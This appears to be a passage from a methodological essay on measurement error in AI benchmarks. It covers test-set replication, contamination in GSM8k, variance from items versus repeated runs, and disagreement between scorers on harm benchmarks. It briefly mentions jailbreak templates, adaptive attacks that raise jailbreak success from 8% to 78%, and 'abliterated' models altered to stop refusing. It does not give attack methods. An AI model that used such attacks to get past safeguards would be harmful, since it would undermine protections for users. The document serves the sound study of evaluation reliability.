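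About ten workers judged each picture in the original replication. The Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, while the makers of ImageNet had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture that seven or eight workers out of ten selected was therefore more likely to have reached that count by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same count. In a simple model, the replica is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. The pool's share is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. This share shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. With α = β = 2 and n = 10, it is 4/14, or 29%.

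Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture again. The replica's average selection frequency was 80.7%, lower than the original's 85.2%, whereas Recht and colleagues had found it slightly higher (73% against 71%). After Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the replica to match the original and corrected for the remaining noise, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 3.6 (± 1.5).

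Engstrom and colleagues could not say what caused those 3.6 points. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what they are shown, and the correction ignored this source of noise. Workers' standards may also have changed between the two experiments, and the replica's pictures had passed only the new standards, while the original pictures had passed both. Overfitting to the original test set could account for some of the rest. After the correction, each point gained on the old set came with 1.01 points (± 0.09) on the new one, which is indistinguishable from equal progress. This weakened one argument against overfitting, but it still gives no sign that later models had overfitted more than earlier ones.

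The same bias can mislead the developer of a safety benchmark. Suppose the developer runs many prompts made by the recipe in the 200-item example once and keeps the ones that failed. Most of these will be hard prompts, which fail one time in five, so only about 18% will fail if the developer runs them again on the same model. A developer who adjusted the model between the two runs might credit the adjustment with the whole fall from 100% to 18%.

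### GSM1k: new problems for an old mathematics test

Language models have another way to overfit, because their training data includes much of the internet and may include the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues looked for this in GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and reported the results in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. The team checked the answers, matched the size of the numbers in them to GSM8k's, and kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts. They named the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

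They also tested how closely the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates or excludes GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets.

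Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. At 80% accuracy, a score on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about ±2.3 points for new problems of the same kind, and the GSM8k score has its own error. An 8-point drop is therefore too large to be chance. A two-point drop in a single model could easily be chance, so a consistent drop across a family is better evidence.

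Memorisation explains only part of the drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test problems, assuming that a model gives higher probability to text it has trained on. That probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. However, one of the most overfitted models gave the test text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8k problems without any noticeable drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or used the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. Choosing between versions this way creates the selection effect that Breiman and Spector measured in regression.

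A drop did not mean that a model had only memorised answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Like the ImageNet replica, GSM1k is not an exact redraw, as Zhang and colleagues warn, so small differences in scores could come from how the new set was made.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

Generating problems from templates is faster than writing them by hand. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 questions, and accuracy was consistently lower than on the 100 originals. They took this as a sign that language models have limited powers of logical reasoning.

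The 5,000 questions contain far less information than 5,000 separate problems would. A model that finds one version of a question hard will probably find most of the other 49 hard too. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the models, all with openly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters, and allowed for this dependence. They used a mixed model, a regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty:

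log-odds of a correct answer = baseline of the template + b × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original).

A negative b means the model does worse on variants. To judge whether b could be zero, they resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times, keeping all versions of a question together, and refitted the regression each time. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference, even before correcting for testing 20 models at once.

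The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in range. When Długosz and colleagues added a term for the total size of the numbers in each question, the difference between variants and originals was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For Phi-2, the difference also disappeared when the prompt asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 seems to have had trouble calculating with larger numbers rather than working out what to calculate.

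The data still support the claim that some models did worse on the variants. For two of them, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns learned in training. But the data do not establish a general failure of reasoning. The agreement among 25 models does not establish one either, because they all answered versions of the same 100 questions, and an unlucky choice of numbers would have lowered all their scores together.

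A non-significant result in the re-evaluation does not show that a model's accuracy stayed the same, because with only 100 templates a real drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Długosz and colleagues also left out the closed models and two other parts of the original study, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues made the questions harder or added irrelevant information. Their criticism does not apply to those results.

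### Changes that should make no difference

Replacing names and numbers assumes that the rest of the question can stay the same without affecting the conclusion. Ball and colleagues tested assumptions of this kind on GPT-4. They generated random lists of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how often one of them occurred. Each list was new, and they ran 500 trials for every combination of list length and condition. The following table gives the share of correct answers:

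| List length | Original question | Other words (airedale, aspidistra) | Counted word makes up 70% of the list, not 50% | Question placed after the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |

For the original question with lists of 20, the usual 95% margin of error is ±4.4 points, but moving the question to the end raised accuracy by 28 points and changing the words lowered it by almost 19. Making the counted word more common lowered accuracy on lists of 20 but raised it on lists of 30.

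The margin of ±4.4 was correct for new lists in the same wording, but far too narrow for the claim that GPT-4 counts correctly 48% of the time, because the experiment sampled 500 lists but only one wording. A safety benchmark that puts 500 harmful requests into one jailbreak template has the same weakness. Its error bar can apply to new requests in that template, but the benchmark can't show how much the result would change with a different template.

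### A safety benchmark with a hidden half

Recht and colleagues wished that the makers of ImageNet had collected a larger set, split it at random and hidden one half for several years. Both halves would then have followed the same recipe, so any difference in scores beyond chance would have come from overfitting. One safety benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has nearly this design. It tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks, built it from two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Developers can obtain the practice set, a tenth of which is public, while the official set stays secret and determines the grade.

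Comparing a model's scores on the practice and official prompts would be a sensitive test of whether the developer had fitted the model to the practice prompts. If 1% of responses break the rules on each set, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so a gap of half a point would be strong evidence of fitting. The scorer could bias the comparison, because MLCommons trained its judge models on responses to practice prompts, and they may judge those more accurately than responses to official prompts.

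A brief search found no published comparison of the two scores for any model, and no safety benchmark rebuilt by the original recipe, so the size of the gap in safety testing is unknown. MLCommons' guide for developers, *Technical Users*, describes an online practice test that uses the private scorer and about half of the full prompt set. It calls this test "a very close approximation to the official test" but gives no figures to support that. Developers are not allowed to publish practice results under the MLCommons name.

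Hidden test questions also become less secret with use. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues favour hidden questions with a published design, but point out that testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer, who could log them. MLCommons holds prompts in reserve for this reason and can watch for overfitting as it swaps them in. Its *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) sets out plans to replace prompts that no longer distinguish between models and to rebalance the set by hazard, difficulty and language. This should keep the benchmark useful for ranking, but it makes differences between old and new scores harder to interpret. Removing prompts that every model passes raises the failure rate even if the models haven't changed. Matching new prompts to old ones on difficulty estimated from a limited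 number of runs could also bring back the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNet.

Even a perfect split can reveal only item sampling and overfitting, because the two halves share everything else. Paid suppliers wrote the AILuminate prompts, spread them evenly over the 12 hazards, and imagined either a naive user or one who knew the basics of misleading a chatbot. None of the prompts came from recorded conversations or represents an expert attacker. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A model could score the same on both halves of AILuminate and still be this vulnerable. Ordinary use could also be much safer than either half suggests.

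## NIST's analysis of 22 language models: error bars for these items and for new ones

Redrawing a test set takes a lot of work, and few developers do it. But if the existing items are a random sample of those the same procedure could produce, the results on them are enough to estimate how much the score would change on a new set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) shows how to do this for language models, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. These are GPQA-Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in many languages).

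Keller and colleagues count successes instead of failures, so their benchmark accuracy equals 1 − F and their generalized accuracy equals 1 − Q. None of the three benchmarks measures safety, but the same arithmetic applies to failures on a safety benchmark. The idea of generalized accuracy predates the NIST report. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes the aim of a benchmark as finding out how well a model should do on tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

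### The variance of a score

Suppose a developer draws n items at random and runs the model k times on each. The score S is the share of the nk responses that fail. S depends on chance in both the draw of items and the model's responses to them.

For a given list of items, only the answers vary. One verdict on item x has variance f(x)(1 − f(x)), and averaging k independent verdicts divides that variance by k. Averaging over n items further divides it by n. The runs therefore contribute E[f(1 − f)]/(nk) to the variance of the average score, where E is the average over all items the recipe could produce.

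If the developer could run every item infinitely often, S would equal F exactly, but F would still differ from one list to another. F is the average of n independent draws of f, so its variance is Var(f)/n. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

Var(S) = Var(f)/n + E[f(1 − f)]/(nk).

Only the run term, E[f(1 − f)]/(nk), affects how close S is to F. Both terms affect how close S is to Q, and more runs shrink only the run term.

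With one run per item, the formula simplifies because Var(f) is E(f²) − Q² and E[f(1 − f)] is Q − E(f²), so their sum is Q(1 − Q) however failures are distributed over the items. The two earlier benchmarks with F = 5% therefore look the same after a single run. A second run of each item reveals the difference, because the same items fail again in the benchmark where the model always fails one item in twenty.

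Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this decomposition into language model testing. One of Miller's examples assumes that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives Var(f) = 1/12 and E[f(1 − f)] = 1/6. With 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per item | For these items | For new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.55 |
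| 2 | 2.05 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 2.07 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.05 |

Miller advises increasing k until the run term is small compared with the item term, Var(f)/n. Here the two terms are equal at two runs per item, and in the earlier example with 200 items they are equal at about five.

### The usual standard error

The error bar on a benchmark score is usually the standard deviation of the results across items divided by √n. This is valid for new items because results vary partly with item difficulty, and a new list would contain a different number of hard items.

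For the items in the benchmark, the same error bar is too wide. Every run uses the same items, so differences in their difficulty cannot make S differ from F. With ten runs per item in the table above, the usual method would give 2.25 points instead of the correct 0.92. NIST plots both kinds of interval for GPQA-Diamond, and the usual ones are much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

The correct standard error for these items depends only on the disagreement between runs of the same item. If p̂ is the share of an item's k runs that failed, the squared standard error is the sum of p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) over all n items, divided by n². This requires at least two runs per item, because with one run p̂ is 0 or 1 and each term is 0/0.

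A simpler method is to run the whole benchmark several times and measure how much the total score varies, but this discards most of the information. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated 100 questions with five runs each and found that this method's estimate had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate.

Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose models A and B each take a test of 200 harmful prompts and always respond to a given prompt in the same way. A fails 16 prompts and B fails 10, including 4 that both fail. A's failure rate is 3 points higher, and rerunning the test would give exactly the same result. But this difference comes from only 18 prompts, 12 that only A fails and 6 that only B fails. For new prompts, its standard error is √(18/200 − 0.03²)/√200, or 2.1 points, so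 a difference of 3 points could easily be chance. B is the better choice if users will send only those 200 prompts, but the test is weak evidence about which model is safer on other prompts.

A model may also have no failures on a safety benchmark, which is rare in tests of ability. Both standard errors are then zero, even if F and Q are not. Suppose 200 items with 50 runs each produce no failures. With 95% confidence, F is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Q could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, because repeated runs of the same item may add no information about Q. If the recipe produced an always-failed item 1.5% of the time, 200 draws would have about a 5% chance of including none.

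### A mixed model of difficulty

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, the kind of regression that Długosz and colleagues used to re-analyse GSM-Symbolic. In its simplest form, the chance p that model m fails item i follows

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + u,

where a depends only on the model and u only on the item. A higher a means a model that fails more often, and a higher u means an item that causes more failures.

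An ordinary regression would estimate a separate u for each item, and these estimates would describe only those items. A mixed model instead treats each u as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. This makes item difficulty a random effect, as Clark wanted for words. The software then looks for the values of a and τ that make the observed results most probable, averaging over each item's possible difficulties.

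The last step is to calculate Q for each model by averaging p over the whole distribution of u. For example, if a = −4 and τ = 2, the model fails an item of average difficulty 1.8% of the time, but Q is 6.8%. About 70% of failures come from the hardest 16% of items.

On both real and simulated data, NIST found that a well-specified mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as a plain average, but with narrower intervals. Fitting the regression to all 22 language models at once uses every model's answers to estimate each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models.

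A developer can also use a mixed model to decide whether to add more items or more runs. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. With one run per question, both tasks have the same total variance, 0.83 × 0.17. On the logic task, more of that variance came from differences between runs of the same question, so extra runs would help more. On the table task, more of it came from differences between questions, so extra questions would help more.

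The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple model above assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution, that an item's difficulty raises every language model's log-odds of failure by the same amount, and that items are independent draws. NIST notes that a mixed model offers some ways to check its assumptions.

In safety testing, an item's difficulty is unlikely to be the same for every model. For example, the jailbreaks that OpenAI's attacker models wrote to defeat GPT models are hard for those models in particular. Assuming a normal distribution is also risky when failures are rare, because Q then depends heavily on the hardest items, and a benchmark may contain only a few of them. Wang is sceptical of item response theory, a closely related family of statistical models, because earlier studies found that it worked poorly on language model results. When answers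 vary a lot between runs, a few answers are weak evidence of how hard a question is.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each item is a separate draw, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong.

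The remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Its square is the usual squared standard error plus, for every pair of items in the same group, the product of their deviations from the average score, divided by n². These products are mostly positive when items in a group tend to pass or fail together, which makes the standard error larger, and they roughly cancel when the items are unrelated.

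Miller compared the two calculations on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave no more precision than about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed (0.46 to 0.51).

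Repeated runs of one item also form a group, like the variants of one GSM-Symbolic template. If a developer enters each run into the usual formula as a separate result, the error bar will be too narrow for new items.

### Run noise and item noise in comparisons

When two models take the same test, an analyst can compare them item by item. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(f_A − f_B)/n + {E[f_A(1 − f_A)] + E[f_B(1 − f_B)]}/(nk).

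If the same items are hard for both models, most of the variation in difficulty cancels in f_A − f_B. The run noise doesn't cancel, because the randomness in one model's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's.

Wang calls the item part data noise and the run part prediction noise, and measured them for many pairs of models. The example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much pairing and averaging over repeated runs can help two models that each solve about half of the problems:

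| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one run | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing or averaging alone removes only about a third of the error. Pairing cancels most of the item noise and averaging removes the run noise, so together they reduce the error to a third or less of its original size. The error in the last row still applies to new problems, because it includes the item noise that pairing does not cancel.

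In paired comparisons, Wang found that prediction noise (from the runs) is usually larger than data noise (from the questions). On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The main exception was at low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

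Turning the temperature down is therefore a poor way to make a score more precise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, each chance above one half becomes 1 and each chance below it becomes 0. The run noise disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it. A developer who lowers the temperature also measures a different configuration from the one users will get.

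Wang's finding supports rerunning items to rank models, but not to estimate one model's failure rate, because item noise cancels only when models are compared. Wang also found that, across a benchmark's questions, the chance of a correct answer roughly follows a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. Under that distribution, item variance and run variance are equal, so unlimited reruns would reduce a single model's standard error by only 29%. However, Wang's data come entirely from tests with correct answers, and refusals may behave differently.

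A paired comparison of models needs their results on each item, which developers often keep private. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed the published scores of nine 2024-era models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Only total scores were available, so the comparison had to be unpaired. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

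### How often refusals change on a rerun

Rerunning the same prompts isolates the fixed-design part of the error. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label in five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

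Part of this variation comes from the scorer. At temperature zero, 81 prompts changed label for Qwen 2.5 7B. For at least 9 of them, the model had written identical text all five times, so the change came only from the judge. Having a third label, partial compliance, also adds to the variation. Pooled over all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. In a more detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the instability was concentrated in a few topics. About 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

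The share of prompts that change is a poor summary of risk because it depends on the number of runs. A prompt with a failure probability of 10% has a 41% chance of giving mixed results in five runs and an 88% chance in twenty. The average failure rate has no such dependence. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show this with 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark organised by categories of risk. They ran every prompt 5 times on two small models, and then 150 times in a separate batch:

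| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Thirty times as many runs doubled or tripled the number of prompts known to fail, but the estimate of F hardly moved. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. That is right for a verdict on a single prompt, and for anyone trying to find failures. For an average over thousands of prompts, the run noise is already small after a few runs, at least when one judge scores everything. (In a check of 200 responses, Broadwater and Broadwater's judge agreed with a human 80% of the time, and no amount of rerunning corrects a consistent error of that kind.)

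The uncertainty about new prompts is much larger than the 0.04-point change in Qwen's failure rate. If the 5,694 prompts were independent draws, the standard error for new prompts could be up to 0.35 points. But the prompts fall into 314 groups of related content. In the extreme case where all prompts in a group pass or fail together, the benchmark would be only as precise as 314 independent prompts, and the standard error would be about 1.5 points. The true standard error is probably between these two figures.

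A large number of runs can make a rate look precise even when its error for new prompts is much larger. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 AIR-Bench prompts, up to 100 times each. Gemma 3n E4B gave harmful answers or failed to refuse in 19.5% of 9,000 responses. Broadwater multiplies such rates by the number of queries to forecast incidents in use, giving 19,504 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. The run noise in this rate is at most 0.4 points, but the standard error for new prompts from the same recipe could be as high as 4 points. Broadwater also assumes that every query in use is like the test prompts, so the forecast leaves out the whole prompt-mix gap.

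Apart from GPT-4o, one of the four models in Broadwater's study, these results all come from small open models, and newer models may vary less. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, running each version of the question 50 times. They then estimated the sure payment that each model valued as highly as the gamble. The standard deviation of this estimate from run to run was 0.03 tokens or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. In OpenAI's models, the variation mostly fell from one generation to the next. A gamble with a calculable best answer is very different from a borderline harmful request, so this result is only a reason to be cautious about applying Larsen's percentages to frontier models. Some recent models do still vary. *API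 Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports test–retest reliabilities of 91.0% to 95.5% for two recent GPT models on BBQ, a test of social bias.

### Whether the population exists

Miller describes the population behind a benchmark as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", so one could object that it is imaginary. Few benchmarks are random samples. Larsen, for example, merged two published lists of harmful prompts and removed near-duplicates. A standard error for new items describes how much the score would vary if the items were randomly drawn again. If they were never drawn at random, it is unclear what repeating the draw would mean. NIST's definition of generalized accuracy refers to questions "similar to those in the benchmark", but "similar" can mean having the same topic, the same writers or the same difficulty.

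Defenders of the method can reply that the interval is then a lower bound on the uncertainty. Items in a random sample differ from the population only by chance, but generalising from a convenience sample adds an unknown bias from how people chose the items.

This reply is right about most benchmarks, but the bound isn't strict. AILuminate's prompts are spread evenly over 12 hazards, so any list built the same way would contain the same share of each. The plain formula treats differences between hazards as chance error, which makes the interval too wide for a benchmark built this way. Calculating the variance within each hazard separately corrects this. Item noise is also irrelevant when only the listed items matter. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are public, and the same applies to a company that only wants to know whether a model still answers 50 known jailbreaks.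 Intervals from a mixed model are a less secure lower bound than the plain ones, because they are narrower only if the mixed model's assumptions hold.

A lower bound can also be far below the real uncertainty. Accuracy on the new ImageNet test set dropped by more than ten times the chance error, even though the team had tried to follow the original method for building the set. Prompts from the public aren't produced by a benchmark's method, so the difference could be even larger.

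The interval is therefore more useful for rejecting claims than for supporting them. If a new model's failure rate is one percentage point lower than the old one's, and the standard error of that difference for new items is also one point, the developer has not shown an improvement even under the most favourable assumption about the items. A drop of five points would pass this test, but whether users would see a similar drop depends on what they ask, which cannot be calculated from the benchmark's results.

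## Five harm benchmarks with their scorers, formats and software wrappers exchanged

An error bar for new items accounts only for a change of prompts, with everything else held fixed, including the scorer, the answer format and any software around the model. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, applies the reasoning about items to all these conditions at once.

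The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes the problem in assessing workers. An examiner watches someone do a few tasks on one day but wants to know how well that person does the job across all tasks, days and observers. Tasks, days and observers are facets of the measurement. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that a facet is random if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the levels in the study, and fixed otherwise. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, calls the acceptable conditions the universe and uses "population" only for the objects being measured. For a safety benchmark, items, scorers and formats belong to the universe, and the population consists of language models.

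A study supports claims only about the facets it varied. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model generalises only to that prompt and that model. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise argues that rescoring the same responses with the same judge does not measure how much the choice of scorer affects the scores.

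Suppose, as a made-up example, that scorers differ in severity, which moves every model's failure rate up or down together, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each scorer also treats some models more harshly than others, with a standard deviation of 5 points. One scorer's figure then estimates a model's average rate over all acceptable scorers with a standard error of √(15² + 5²), or 15.8 points, known in the theory as absolute error. The error that matters for ranking models, known as relative error, is only 5 points, because a scorer's severity affects all models equally. Averaging three scorers reduces the absolute error to 9.1 points and the relative error to 2.9, but adding items reduces neither.

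The generalizability coefficient, G, summarises how well a test separates models:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + relative error variance).

If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, one scorer gives G = 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5, and three scorers give 0.75.

### One set of responses, five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, varied two facets, prompts and scorers. They used five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers, and paired each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three "abliterated" models (altered to stop them refusing), and six fine-tuned models, some of them for finance or medicine.

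Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer. Differences between scorers on the same prompts therefore can't come from the model's behaviour or from chance in its answers. They bear only on the measurement gap, the difference between what a scorer counts as a failure and the harm that matters. The differences were very large for the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark:

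| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | any level of answer | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | a specific and convincing answer without refusal | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | anything that raises ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | about 0.29 |
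| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

The highest and lowest rates are 85 points apart, so under any single definition of harm, at least one of those two scorers is wrong by about 43 points or more. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates near the maximum on the other benchmarks' prompts, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models. Without it, the highest rate is still almost four times the lowest.

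Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they swapped either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for swapping scorers and 0.099 for swapping prompts. Swapping scorers had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05, one-sided), but the researchers call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small. Several of the models also belong to the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 13 unrelated models would.

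The figure for prompts is loosely relevant to the prompt-mix gap, because it shows how much the rate can change between recipes that start from similar policies. But all five recipes produce prompts that test those policies, so switching from any of them to ordinary traffic could change the rate much more.

Some scorers' rates varied less across prompt sets than others'. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT gave nearly the same average rate on their own prompts (0.201 and 0.211), but across prompt sets the standard deviation was 0.056 for the JailbreakBench scorer and 0.142 for the StrongREJECT scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the JailbreakBench scorer's smaller variation to its strict threshold. A scorer whose rates vary little can still be wrong, for instance if it misses harmful answers that contain few details.

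How much scorers disagreed also depended on the prompts, with the most disagreement on HarmEval's, which its makers had filtered with a toxicity classifier. That filter tends to select offensively worded questions, which may have no clearly harmful answer for scorers to agree on.

### Which rankings and harm categories survive the swap

Severity cancels in a ranking, so rankings should be more stable than rates. They were more stable at the extremes, where Gemma-2-9B stayed among the three safest models in every combination and two of the three abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. But the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved considerably, and one finance model spanned nine places. A buyer hardly needs a benchmark to avoid a model altered to stop refusing. A benchmark would be most useful for the close comparisons in the middle, but these depended most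 on the choice of prompts and scorer.

Agreement also varied by type of harm. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models with how similarly a single benchmark ranked them across categories. If a benchmark's fraud score measures something specific to fraud, it should correlate more strongly with another benchmark's fraud score than with its own benchmark's scores for other harms. Only four of ten categories met this standard, and by small margins. For fraud, the best case, the correlation was 0.842 between benchmarks and 0.813 across categories within a benchmark.

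Those margins are too small to separate one category from another, but agreement between benchmarks varies enough to do so. The correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same harm was between 0.78 and 0.85 for six categories, including fraud, adult content and malware. It was 0.29 for privacy, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. In those three categories, a benchmark's scores correlated much more strongly with its own scores for unrelated harms (about 0.7) than with another benchmark's scores for the same harm.

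One reason is that scorers treat explanations differently. If someone asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers penalise any substantial answer, while others penalise only step-by-step instructions. Another possible reason is that "privacy" covers different things in different benchmarks, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label. They treat this analysis as exploratory.

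### More judges or more items

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied generalizability theory to a small part of AILuminate, which keeps half of its prompts hidden. Three judge models scored 141 responses from four chatbots to 36 public prompts, under several wordings of the judge's instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. The wording of the instructions had almost no effect on average (under 0.5% of the variance), but its effect differed between judges, which accounted for another 12.4%.

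These shares come from Messing's own panel of judges. MLCommons, which funded the work, uses its own trained scorer for AILuminate, so the shares do not describe the error in official AILuminate grades. They do show where anyone who picks one judge from such a panel should spend money. Messing estimates that three judges with three wordings each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would cost 120 times as much as a single judge and reduce the error only slightly further.

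Confidence intervals that account only for variation among items become less reliable as a test grows, because they narrow around one judge's result. Messing showed this with recorded comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. With 100 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage of the average over all judges and wordings. With 2,000, they contained that average only 78% of the time.

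Averaging judges reduces the part of the measurement gap on which they differ, but not any error they all share. You also can't tell from the decomposition which judge is right. For that you need human labels or other reliable answers.

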